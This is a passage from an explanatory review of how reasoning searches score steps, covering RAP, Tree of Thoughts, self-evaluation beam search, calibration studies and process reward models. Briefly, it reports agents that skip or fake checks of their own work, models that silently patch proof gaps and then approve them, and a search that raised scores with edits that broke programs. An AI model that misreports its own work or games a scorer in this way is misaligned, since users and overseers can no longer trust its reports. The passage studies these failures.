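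Self-evaluation alone was a poor guide. Hao and colleagues explain that judging a Blocksworld move takes several steps of reasoning, which makes it nearly as hard as solving the original problem. Moves also have short, fixed wordings, so their likelihoods are easy to compare. Adding self-evaluation to the other two scores raised the rate from 0.88 to 0.91, but the main experiments left it out.

The paper doesn't state which problems the ablation used. All six rates match whole numbers of problems out of 57, and 0.88 is also the main result for the 57 four-step problems, so the ablation probably used those. If so, the improvement from 0.88 to 0.91 is from 50 problems solved to 52, too small to show that self-evaluation helped. The gap between 0.88 and 0.46 is 24 problems, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

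### GSM8K: helpful questions and consistent answers

GSM8K is a collection of school maths word problems. In one example from RAP's prompt, three fireflies are dancing, four less than a dozen join them, and two fly away, and the problem is to find how many remain. A step is a sub-question, such as how many fireflies joined, and the world model answers it. The state is the set of values found so far. After the answer 12 − 4 = 8, the next sub-question can be the original one, and its answer is 3 + 8 − 2 = 9.

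No simple rule can list the permitted sub-questions, so there is no filter here. Hao and colleagues score each step with a weighted geometric mean:

$$r = h^{\alpha}\,c^{1-\alpha}$$

Here h is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when prompted to judge whether the sub-question is helpful, c is the confidence in its answer to the sub-question, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The table uses invented scores and α = 0.5 to compare this formula with an ordinary average.

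| Sub-question | Helpful (h) | Confidence (c) | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many fireflies joined? | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| How many is a dozen? | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| How many remained? (asked at once) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The ordinary average and the geometric mean hardly differ when the two scores are similar, but they diverge when one score is much lower. The answer to the question about a dozen is certain, but the question contributes very little, so the average gives it 0.53 and the geometric mean gives it 0.22. Under the geometric mean, one low score greatly reduces the reward, and a score of zero makes the reward zero. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product h × c, so it ranks candidate steps in the same order as a SayCan-style product would.

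The strength of the veto depends on α. For the question about a dozen, the reward is 0.09 if α is 0.8, but 0.55 if α is 0.2, which is too high to act as a veto. The probability of "Yes" can be close to zero, but the confidence can't fall below 0.1 because the most common of ten answers must appear at least once. Even if all ten samples give different answers, a step with h = 1 still has a reward of 0.32 at equal weights.

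Next, the search has to turn the rewards of single steps into a Q for a whole line of reasoning. For GSM8K, RAP uses the best average reward found among the continuations:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\max\ \operatorname{avg}(r_t,r_{t+1},\ldots,r_l)$$

Q is the highest average reward among the continuations from the current step t, with each average taken from step t to the final step l. Suppose one continuation has rewards of 0.75 and 0.60, and another has 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90. Their averages are 0.675 and 0.85, so Q is 0.85.

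Averaging the rewards keeps long traces from gaining an advantage through length alone. All the rewards are positive, so if RAP added them up, five mediocre steps at 0.4 each would total 2.0 and beat two good steps at 0.9 each, which total 1.8.

But the average also lets a trace score well despite one bad step, whereas the geometric mean gives a step a low reward if any one factor is low enough. A trace with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.70, which beats a trace with four rewards of 0.65. If the step that scored 0.1 supplied a wrong number, the final answer is probably wrong too.

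RAP also leaves out the parts of the score that are slow to compute during simulation. For GSM8K, it drops confidence, which needs several sampled answers, and chooses steps by helpfulness alone.

When only the final answer matters, RAP can also combine the traces from different passes, which Hao and colleagues call RAP-Aggregation. It adds up the step rewards of all traces that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. If two traces reach 9 with totals of 1.5 and 1.3, and one reaches 17 with a total of 1.9, RAP returns 9, because its combined total is 2.8. This is a vote weighted by each trace's total reward, so longer traces can count for more because they have more step rewards to add.

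The baselines in the next table include least-to-most prompting and self-consistency. Least-to-most prompting also divides a problem into sub-questions but writes all of them before answering any. Self-consistency samples several solutions and returns the most common answer.

| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 29.4% |
| Chain of thought, vote of ten | 46.8% |
| Least-to-most | 25.5% |
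| Least-to-most, vote of ten | 42.5% |
| RAP, 1 pass | 40.0% |
| RAP, 10 passes | 48.6% |
| RAP, 10 passes with aggregation | 51.6% |

RAP with ten passes scores 48.8% in the paper's text and 48.6% in its table, but the difference doesn't affect any comparison. RAP leads a vote over ten solutions by only about two percentage points with a single selected trace, or about five with aggregation. The budgets weren't equal either, because each RAP pass proposes several sub-questions, scores them and answers them repeatedly, while the vote needs only ten solutions.

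The ablation for GSM8K used the first 300 problems and kept confidence in every version:

| Scores in use | 1 pass | 10 passes | 10 passes with aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 35.0% | 44.7% | 49.0% |
| Confidence and self-evaluation | 41.0% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| Confidence and likelihood | 37.3% | 42.3% | 44.3% |

Self-evaluation helped most when the search was short. With one pass, it added six points, or 18 more problems solved, but it added only one problem with ten passes and four with aggregation. Hao and colleagues conclude that it takes little compute and helps guide which steps to explore first. This fits the results, since later passes can correct a poor first choice.

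Likelihood helped slightly with one pass but lowered accuracy at ten passes, from 44.7% to 42.3%, and from 49.0% to 44.3% with aggregation. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the freedom of natural language, where unimportant words can change the probability of a sentence. In Blocksworld, likelihood was the most useful score. Self-evaluation helped more here than in Blocksworld because, they argue, a model can often recognise a calculation error it failed to avoid.

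With 300 problems, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about three points. Testing every version on the same problems makes the comparisons somewhat more precise, but a change of two points is still weak evidence. The drop of almost five points (14 problems) with aggregation is more convincing. Every version includes confidence, so we can't learn from this experiment how well either of the other scores works by itself.

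### PrOntoQA: self-evaluation alone

PrOntoQA consists of logic problems in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and prove its answer. In an example from RAP's prompt, the statement is that Sally is not bony. The state is the fact currently in use, such as "Sally is an insect". A step selects a rule, and the world model applies it to produce the next fact.

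Two rules apply to Sally at this point. The first says that every insect is an arthropod, which leads to a proof because arthropods are not bony. The second says that every insect is six-legged, which is equally valid but doesn't lead to a proof. Oddly, the solved example in the prompt uses the second rule.

The only reward in this task is self-evaluation, and its prompt includes a few labelled examples of reasoning steps. Q is again the best average of future rewards. If the model judges only correctness, both rules about insects should get a "Yes", and the search must go further to reveal that one is a dead end. In Hao and colleagues' example, RAP reached a dead end, passed the low score back to the earlier steps, then tried alternatives.

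The experiment used 500 problems whose proofs take three to five steps, with 20 passes for RAP and 20 samples for self-consistency. RAP answered 94.2% of the problems correctly, 4.4 points more than self-consistency. It produced a fully correct proof for 78.8%, 14 points more than chain of thought.

RAP's two results differ by 15.4 percentage points, so at least 15.4% of the problems had a right answer and a faulty proof. Checking only the true-or-false answers would miss these errors. Because Hao and colleagues did no ablation for this task, we can't separate the effect of the self-evaluation score from that of the search and the world model.

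### Repeating the comparison with newer models

LLaMA-33B was a weak reasoner by the standards of the following year. It answered 29.4% of GSM8K correctly with a single chain of thought, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 93% in 2024 tests by Hao and colleagues. They also repeated the RAP comparison using Llama 2 70B, a larger open model. They allowed ten passes and included Tree of Thoughts, a search method that scores steps but has no separate world model. For each task, the table gives the better result from the two versions of Tree of Thoughts.

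| Task | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answers | 54% | 58% | 64% |
| AQuA (algebra), answers | 34% | 42% | 47% |
| Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzle) | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| PrOntoQA, proofs | 58% | 52% | 59% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge), answers | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| Blocksworld | 5% | 9% | 51% |

The scores changed with the task again. For the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, RAP prompted the model to estimate how likely it was that the remaining numbers could make 24. For PrOntoQA, the new version used likelihood as well as self-evaluation. RAP's proofs scored only one point higher than chain of thought's, compared with 14 points in 2023, though the model, the prompts and the number of passes had all changed.

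Blocksworld shows by far the largest gain. The world model, which Hao and colleagues credit for this gain, can't fully explain it, because RAP's reward in this task included the number of goals met, while Tree of Thoughts mainly used self-evaluation and likelihood. In the 2023 ablation, removing the goal count nearly halved RAP's success rate with the world model still in place.

For StrategyQA, Hao and colleagues had GPT-4 check the traces as well as the answers, using a list of typical errors. RAP's answers were slightly more accurate than those from chain of thought, but only 28% of its traces passed, compared with 34%. One question asked whether Kublai Khan or his grandfather practised monogamy. RAP correctly answered no, but its trace included a harem of 7,000 women, a number GPT-4 marked as false. Asking one sub-question after another encouraged the model to add details that the answer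 didn't need. RAP scored these steps by usefulness and confidence, so a step could score well even if some of its details were false.

Lee and colleagues compared RAP with a vote among ten chain-of-thought solutions on three smaller models. They ran RAP for ten passes, with helpfulness and confidence as the reward, and tested both methods on 400 problems from GSM8K and 400 from ARC, a set of school science questions.

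| Model | GSM8K, vote of ten | GSM8K, RAP | ARC, vote of ten | ARC, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.7% | 37.2% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.5% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 70.5% |

RAP's advantage over voting had disappeared. It beat voting in one of the six comparisons, by 0.2 points, and needed 12 to 31 times as many calls to the model. On ARC with Llama 3 8B, RAP took an average of 151 seconds per question, compared with 14 for voting.

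Voting did well on easy problems, where the ten solutions mostly agreed, while RAP was more accurate on hard ones, where they disagreed. The averages don't show this difference. Lee and colleagues therefore take the vote first and start a tree search only when the answers are too varied. In their timing test on ARC, the vote settled about two thirds of the questions without a search.

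## 2023 to 2025: Other scores obtained by prompting, and how accurate they must be

In RAP's self-evaluation, a language model judges one step at a time. Other methods from 2023 and 2024 prompt the model to judge how promising a partial solution is as a whole, or combine its judgment with signals such as likelihood. These scores need no training, so they take little effort to set up, but they can guide a search only if they are accurate enough.

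### Sure, maybe or impossible

Designers had previously either programmed search heuristics by hand or trained them. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a third option, in which the language model reasons briefly about a partial solution and then rates it. They tested this on the Game of 24, where each step combines two of the remaining numbers and the game ends after three steps.

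At each position, the model tries a few ways of finishing and then labels the remaining numbers. It labels them "sure" if it quickly finds a solution (as with 5 + 5 + 14), "impossible" if they are clearly too small or too big (as with 1, 2 and 3), and "maybe" otherwise. The table applies these labels to three possible first steps from 4, 9, 10 and 13.

| First step | Numbers left | Plausible label | Can they make 24? |
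|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | Maybe | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible | No |

The arithmetic in all three steps is correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, call a step valid if it obeys the rules of the game and viable if it can still lead to a solution. The labels measure viability, so they are a rough estimate of value and belong under desirability. They don't measure whether a step's arithmetic is correct, so a miscalculated step can still be labeled "sure" if the wrong numbers can make 24.

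The "maybe" for 9, 9 and 10 is too high a rating, but it only adds some work to the search. A wrong "impossible" is worse, because it can remove the only route to a solution. Yao and colleagues reduce the effect of occasional wrong labels by sampling three labels for each position, then run a beam search that keeps the best five positions after each step.

They tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games:

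| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Answer without written steps | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote of 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Any of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one position | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five positions | 74% |

About 60% of the chain-of-thought solutions had already failed after the first step, which is why choosing steps well helps so much here, even when the search keeps only one position. The advantage depends on the task and the model. GPT-3.5 reached only 19% with the same method. On GSM8K, a simple version of Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score from 86% with chain of thought to 90%.

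Some tasks have no clear test of whether they have been completed successfully. For a short creative-writing task, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write five plans, compare them and vote five times for the best, then do the same with five passages. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the authors found the resulting passage more coherent in 41 cases and the chain-of-thought passage more coherent in 21. Voting avoids scoring coherence numerically, but it gives only a relative score, so a plan can win even if all five are poor.

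In small crosswords, the search abandoned a partly filled grid whenever GPT-4 labelled any remaining clue impossible to fill. It sometimes abandoned correct grids, because the puzzles contained rare words such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum" that GPT-4 took for a misspelling. Without this pruning, the search found correct solutions to three puzzles that it had otherwise missed. However, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%, so pruning helped on average despite the wrong labels.

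### Mixing a verdict with likelihood

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, combine the policy's probability for each step with the model's confidence that the step is correct. The score of a partial solution with T steps is:

$$E(s_1,\ldots,s_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(s_t)^{\lambda}\,C(s_t)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here P(s_t) is the probability that the policy assigns to step t given the earlier steps. C(s_t) is the probability that the model assigns to the option for "correct" when it is shown the solution so far and a multiple-choice question about the latest step. The weight λ is 0.5 in the main experiments.

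Suppose that for 2x + 6 = 10, the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to dropping the 6 and 0.3 to subtracting 6 from both sides. If the model's confidence in these steps is 0.1 and 0.9, their scores are √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.24 and √(0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.52. Ranking by likelihood alone would put the wrong step first, but ranking by the combined score puts the right one first. Neither factor directly measures desirability. Adding 5 to both sides is also correct but doesn't help solve the equation, and only a low likelihood would lower its score.

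The formula weights the two factors as RAP does for GSM8K, but it multiplies the results over the whole trace, while RAP averages them. One very bad step therefore lowers the score of everything after it. Xie and colleagues also add randomness to the beam search by sampling which partial solutions to keep, favoring those with high scores. This gives more varied solutions for a final vote.

They tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. For the maths problems, the model wrote its steps as lines of a Python program.

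| Task | Without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one trace | 72.0% | 80.2% |
| GSM8K, vote | 80.4% | 85.5% |
| AQuA, vote | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| StrategyQA, one trace | 73.2% | 77.2% |

The abstract lists relative gains of 6.34%, 9.56% and 5.46% over the baseline on the three benchmarks, which correspond to absolute gains of 5.1, 5.6 and 4.0 percentage points. On GSM8K, the single-trace gain grew with solution length, from 5.5 points for the shortest group to 9.8 for the longest, as expected if the score stops errors from accumulating.

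The search also used far more computation. For one GSM8K trace, it processed about 27,700 tokens, while an ordinary vote reached nearly the same accuracy with 7,400. Xie and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at similar budgets, using Llama 2 13B. The search beat voting on GSM8K by 46.1% to 41.8%, but was 0.4 points behind on both commonsense benchmarks. Much of this result is probably explained by the confidence scores, which differed clearly between right and wrong solutions in arithmetic but were almost the same in commonsense questions.

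Accuracy on GSM8K was 80.2% with both factors, and 74.5% and 77.1% with only one or the other. The paper's labels for the two single-factor results contradict its formula, so it is unclear which factor did better alone.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models*, describe LATS, a system that uses another mixture of scores. Instead of training a value function, LATS prompts the model to score each state. It also uses a self-consistency score, which is higher for steps the model proposes repeatedly. LATS takes a weighted sum of the two, so a high score on one can offset a low score on the other.

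### Putting the signals on one scale

Adding scores can rank moves badly when the scores have different ranges. Suppose the log-likelihoods of moves average −12 with a standard deviation of 4, while the log-probabilities from self-evaluation average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Move A scores −8 and −2, and move B scores −10 and −0.5. A's sum is −10 and B's is −10.5, so A ranks higher, although its self-evaluation is unusually poor. If we subtract the average for each type of score and divide by its standard deviation before adding, A gets 1 − 2 = −1 and B gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so B ranks higher.

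Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*, build this correction into a system called SC-MCTS\*. They estimate the averages and spreads from solutions written in advance and update them during the search. Besides likelihood and self-evaluation, their reward includes a measure of how much a large model and a small one disagree about the words of a move. Disagreement is meant to show where the large model's extra ability matters. But the measure is symmetric, so a high value doesn't show that the move is good.

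If a signal's values form separate clusters, SC-MCTS\* rescales each cluster using its own average and spread. This can reverse the order of two scores. With clusters centred on 0.25 and 0.75 and a spread of 0.1 in each, a raw score of 0.45 becomes +2, while a better raw score of 0.55 becomes −2.

Gao and colleagues added the parts one at a time on six-step Blocksworld problems. The percentages match a set of 152 problems, and the counts in the last column assume that total.

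| Version | Accuracy | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 55.9% | |
| Add disagreement between models | 62.5% | 10 |
| Add likelihood | 67.8% | 8 |
| Add self-evaluation | 70.4% | 4 |
| Put the signals on one scale | 73.7% | 5 |
| Retune the exploration weight | 78.9% | 8 |
| Change back-propagation | 80.9% | 3 |

Self-evaluation produced the smallest gain of the three signals, but it was added last, when the search could already use the other two to solve many of the problems self-evaluation might have helped with. Adding the signals in a different order could give different gains. Gao and colleagues conclude that performance depends almost entirely on the reward, yet the search solved more than half of the problems with random scores. Their version of RAP solved 78.3% of the same set, only four problems fewer than the full system.

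### How accurate is accurate enough?

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) directly controlled the scorer's accuracy. The policy was CodeLlama 13B, an open model for writing code. It wrote database queries for questions from the Spider and Bird collections, and Python programs for GSM8K problems.

Chen, White and colleagues' simulated scorer compared each program's result with the right answer to find its true score s, a number from 0 to 1. It then returned s with a chosen probability, such as 0.8, and 1 − s otherwise. They used it with three methods. Re-ranking is best-of-N with five complete programs. Iterative correction repeatedly revises a program, continuing each time from the highest-scoring version. Tree search builds a program one line or clause at a time.

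To score a new step, the tree search had the policy complete the partial program several times, scored the completed programs, and gave the step the highest of those scores. In an early trial, language models judged partial programs poorly when given them directly. The accuracy thresholds therefore apply to judging finished programs, and may differ for a scorer of single steps.

Tree search did worse than both other methods when the scorer's accuracy was 80% or lower. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform them. With a perfect scorer, it answered 76.2% of the Spider questions correctly, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. But it was at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it kept writing programs to completion.

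A search can be so sensitive to its scorer's accuracy because the chance of an error grows with each choice. If a search must make six correct choices in a row and can't go back, a scorer that is right 80% of the time gets all six right in 26% of cases, and one that is right 90% of the time does so in 53%. Re-ranking makes only one choice, although it has to find a correct program among its five samples. In practice, tree search can sometimes return to another branch, so these figures exaggerate the difference.

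Chen, White and colleagues also measured how often real models scored a correct program higher than a wrong one, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with execution results | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

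We can roughly compare these figures with the simulated thresholds. When answers are either right or wrong, a simulated scorer with 90% accuracy also ranks 90% of such pairs correctly, if ties count as half. By that standard, GPT-4 Turbo was accurate enough for tree search on GSM8K, but Chen, White and colleagues left it out of the full search experiments because of its cost. For maths, their conclusion that the models of the time were not accurate enough is therefore based on weaker scorers.

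The last row shows the effect of running each program, rejecting it if it fails, and showing the model its output. This simple use of a symbolic checker greatly improved the scores for database queries. Even so, tree search did not significantly outperform re-ranking in any experiment with a real scorer. On Spider, the best scorer gave 67.5% with tree search and 70.3% with re-ranking.

Real scorers' errors are also less random than simulated ones, so a search for high scores will keep finding the same kind of error. When CodeLlama revised its GSM8K programs, it often added explanations in ordinary language, which stopped the programs from running. The explanations shared words with the problem, so CodeLlama gave these programs higher scores, and accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt without search.

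The results from Chen, Wang and colleagues seem to contradict this emphasis on the scorer. They tested Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 with Llama 3 models as policy and scorer, and a smaller model, Gemma 2B, as a third scorer:

| Policy | Scorer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 1.29% |
| 8B | 70B | 1.85% |
| 70B | 2B | 10.76% |
| 70B | 8B | 33.38% |
| 70B | 70B | 33.76% |

A larger policy raised the success rate greatly, while replacing the 8B scorer with the 70B one barely changed it. But that replacement barely changed the accuracy of the scores either, since the two models judged positions about equally well. With the much weaker 2B scorer, the success rate fell by two thirds, to near the 10.44% that the 70B policy reached with chain of thought. The success rate also rose when Chen, Wang and colleagues simulated more accurate scorers. A model's size is therefore a poor guide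 to how well it scores, and a good scorer can't help if the policy never proposes a viable step.

### Why models overrate their own steps

A score is well calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that about 80% of the steps scored 0.8 are correct. Self-evaluation tends to be overconfident, giving scores higher than the success rate. One likely reason is that the same model writes and judges each step, so if it misunderstands a word in the problem, both are affected. The model is also less likely to make errors it can easily recognise, so the errors it does make are often ones it can't recognise.

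The chance that an approved step is correct also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a model approves 95% of correct steps and 40% of wrong ones. If 70% of its steps are correct, 85% of the approved steps are correct. On harder problems where only 20% of its steps are correct, that share falls to 37%. A model that assigns the same confidence to approved steps in both cases will be badly overconfident on the harder problems, where search would be most useful.

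Style can also distort the confidence score. Xie and colleagues found that plausible but wrong reasoning could score high, while a poorly named variable or a cautious phrase such as "it seems" could lower the score.

Beam search depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence that preserves the order doesn't affect it. Overconfidence becomes harmful when a system compares the score with a fixed threshold or combines it with another signal. In the earlier example, if the model's confidence in dropping the 6 were 0.8 instead of 0.1, that step's combined score would be about 0.69. The wrong step would then beat the right one, at 0.52, although the model still had more confidence in the right step.

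Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured calibration and ranking separately. They prompted Llama 2 13B to judge whether answers were true, and compared its judgments with a score from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The ranking score is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

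| Question set | Calibration error, prompted | Calibration error, activations | Ranking, prompted | Ranking, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | 0.146 | 0.037 | 0.747 | 0.934 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.155 | 0.019 | 0.510 | 0.907 |
| SciQ | 0.132 | 0.018 | 0.848 | 0.937 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.482 | 0.024 | 0.422 | 0.891 |

The prompted score was poorly calibrated on all four sets, and on two of them it ranked answers at or below chance. Rescaling the scores couldn't fix those two sets, because the answers were in the wrong order.

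### Reading confidence from activations, and comparing candidates

To score reasoning steps, Chen, Hu and Hong first trained simple classifiers on individual attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words. The classifiers for some heads distinguished correct steps from wrong ones with up to 85% accuracy. A small predictor then combined the activations of the most informative heads into one confidence score. Unlike scores obtained by prompting alone, this one requires labelled steps and access to the inside of the model, but the language model stays unchanged and the predictor adds almost no computation.

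They added the new confidence score to the policy's average token probability and used the sum to guide a search like that of Xie and colleagues. With Llama 2 13B, this search averaged 58.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for both chain of thought and voting. Their rerun of self-evaluation guided beam search averaged 56.6%, slightly worse than no search. With a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the activation score led by less than one point on average and was behind chain of thought on GSM8K.

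These gains are much smaller than the improvement in calibration. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the wrong steps in the training data by inserting errors into correct solutions, and such errors may be easier to detect than the ones a model makes by itself.

Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning*, return to the side-by-side comparisons of Tree of Thoughts. They argue that separate scores for separate candidates may not be comparable, so their scorer sees the candidates together, explains the differences and picks one. Unlike the original vote, it is a model fine-tuned on pairs of right and wrong options. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, they report:

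| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 76.9% | 170 |
| Vote of 32 | 87.3% | 5,200 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 83.0% | 10,800 |
| RAP | 86.2% | 18,600 |
| Their full system, SWAP | 92.6% | 12,400 |

Both searches with prompted scores did worse than a vote that used less than half as many tokens. SWAP did better, but it also trains its policy and world model. No ablation replaces its comparisons with separate scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the comparisons.

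### How well newer models check themselves

By 2026, models were much better at finding errors, but no 2026 measurement repeats the 2024 test of scorers inside a search. The closest evidence on step-by-step checking comes from reasoning models, which check their work as they write. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counts about 19 checks of recent steps per trace and six of a finished answer. When a model corrected a recent step, the new version was more likely to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Checks of the finished answer mostly restated it, whether or not it was correct.

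The wording of the prompt still makes a large difference. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B detected 108 of 140 errors with the strictest single prompt, and all but three with a set of 12 varied prompts. This suggests that one prompted score can greatly understate what a model can detect. However, the count covers only faulty proofs, and a system that rejects a step whenever the model reports an error under any of the 12 prompts may also reject many good steps. A common failure across models was to silently repair a gap in a proof and then approve the proof.

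Agents that work in a computer's command line have to judge their own actions over much longer tasks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten such agents, which checked a finished attempt 99.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete attempt and the final one, though the agents repaired only about half of the errors they found. When a check signalled an error, it was usually right, but the checks missed many errors, so a search can treat a rejection from such a check as stronger evidence than an approval.

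*CLI-Universe* (2026) also finds that checking is the main weakness. Verification failures, which include stopping too early, made up 47% to 60% of all failures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly checked too weakly, while GPT-5.3-Codex often skipped the check or got it wrong. The skipped checks are hard to reconcile with the 99.5% figure, but the two studies use different tasks and definitions, and an agent can run a check that doesn't test what matters.

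Models also still overlook their own unsupported steps. *SAFE* (2026) compares a separate verifier with self-checking on questions that require facts from several passages. Allowing more retries increased the computation self-checking needed without a comparable gain in accuracy, because the model often failed to identify the faulty step and kept revising a solution that had already gone wrong. Of the errors the separate verifier detected, 59% were in the first three steps, where a wrong approval affects most of the solution.

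Training can reduce this weakness. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on verification, and the skill carried over to solutions written by another model.

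## 2022 to 2026: Models trained to mark each step

In the tests of 2023 and 2024, prompted scores were often too inaccurate to guide a search. Developers can instead use examples of steps labeled good or bad to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. The training is fairly routine, so much of the research since 2022 has been about where the labels should come from.

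### How a PRM is built

A PRM starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers collect solutions written by a policy, split them into steps, label the steps and train the model to predict the labels.

Line breaks usually separate the steps, but models differ in where they put them. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that some solutions had a break after every fragment, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. The researchers therefore had a language model redo the breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) avoided this by first training their policy to write one step per line.

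The PRM reads the problem and the solution, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of the network that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. Lightman and colleagues kept the original part and trained it to predict a token that stands for the label. One pass over the solution gives all the step scores.

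Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a solution with K steps is:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\right]$$

Here yᵢ is the label of step i and rᵢ is the PRM's score for it. For a step labeled 1 (correct), a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. The label can also be a fraction such as 0.75, in which case the loss is lowest when the score is also 0.75.

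Steps after an error are hard to label. Suppose a solution to 2x + 6 = 10 drops the 6 and then divides 2x = 10 by 2. The division follows from the line before it but leads to the wrong answer. Lightman et al. and Zhang et al. leave out everything after the first wrong step. Uesato, Kushman et al. (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, label all the later steps incorrect.

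An outcome reward model (ORM) learns in the same way, except that its label is whether the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues attach this label to every step of the solution, so the ORM's score halfway through a solution estimates value.

### One score for a whole trace

Beam search can rank partial solutions by their latest step score, but best-of-N has to compare finished solutions of different lengths, so it needs a rule for combining the step scores. The choice of rule can change which solution ranks first. Suppose a PRM scores two solutions to the same problem. The short one has three steps, scored 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95, and the long one has six steps, each scored 0.90.

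| Rule | Short solution | Long solution | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.90 | Long |
| Product | 0.63 | 0.53 | Short |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.90 | Long |
| Last | 0.95 | 0.90 | Short |

Taking the minimum scores a solution by its weakest step, which favours the long solution here. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. The long solution has a lower product because any of its six steps could be wrong, even though none looks doubtful.

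The choice between these two rules may hardly matter in practice. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. They got 78.2% right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems.

The last score is a better choice when each score estimates the chance of eventual success. If that chance is 0.5 after each of five steps, the solution has a 50% chance of success, but the product is 0.03 because multiplying counts the same uncertainty five times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score clearly outperformed the product and the minimum for several PRMs whose labels came from rollouts. For PRMs trained on judgements of correctness, the product and the minimum did better.

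*Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares rules for a different purpose, choosing which solutions to use in reinforcement learning. Choosing by the minimum produced models that averaged 50.9%, while choosing by the sum produced models that averaged 50.6%. Choosing by the average did better than both.

### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected human labels for model solutions to GSM8K problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The second criterion covers dead ends, so the labels combine feasibility with some desirability. After cleaning, the set contained 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

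For each test problem, a policy with 70 billion parameters wrote 96 solutions. The system then chose one, either by majority vote or by a vote weighted by an ORM's or PRM's scores.

| Method of choice | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both trained scorers helped a lot, but the PRM was hardly better than the ORM. The figures in the last column are uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The PRM's error rate is 0.5% if both annotators must report an error for it to count, and 6.5% if one report is enough. The ORM's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on.

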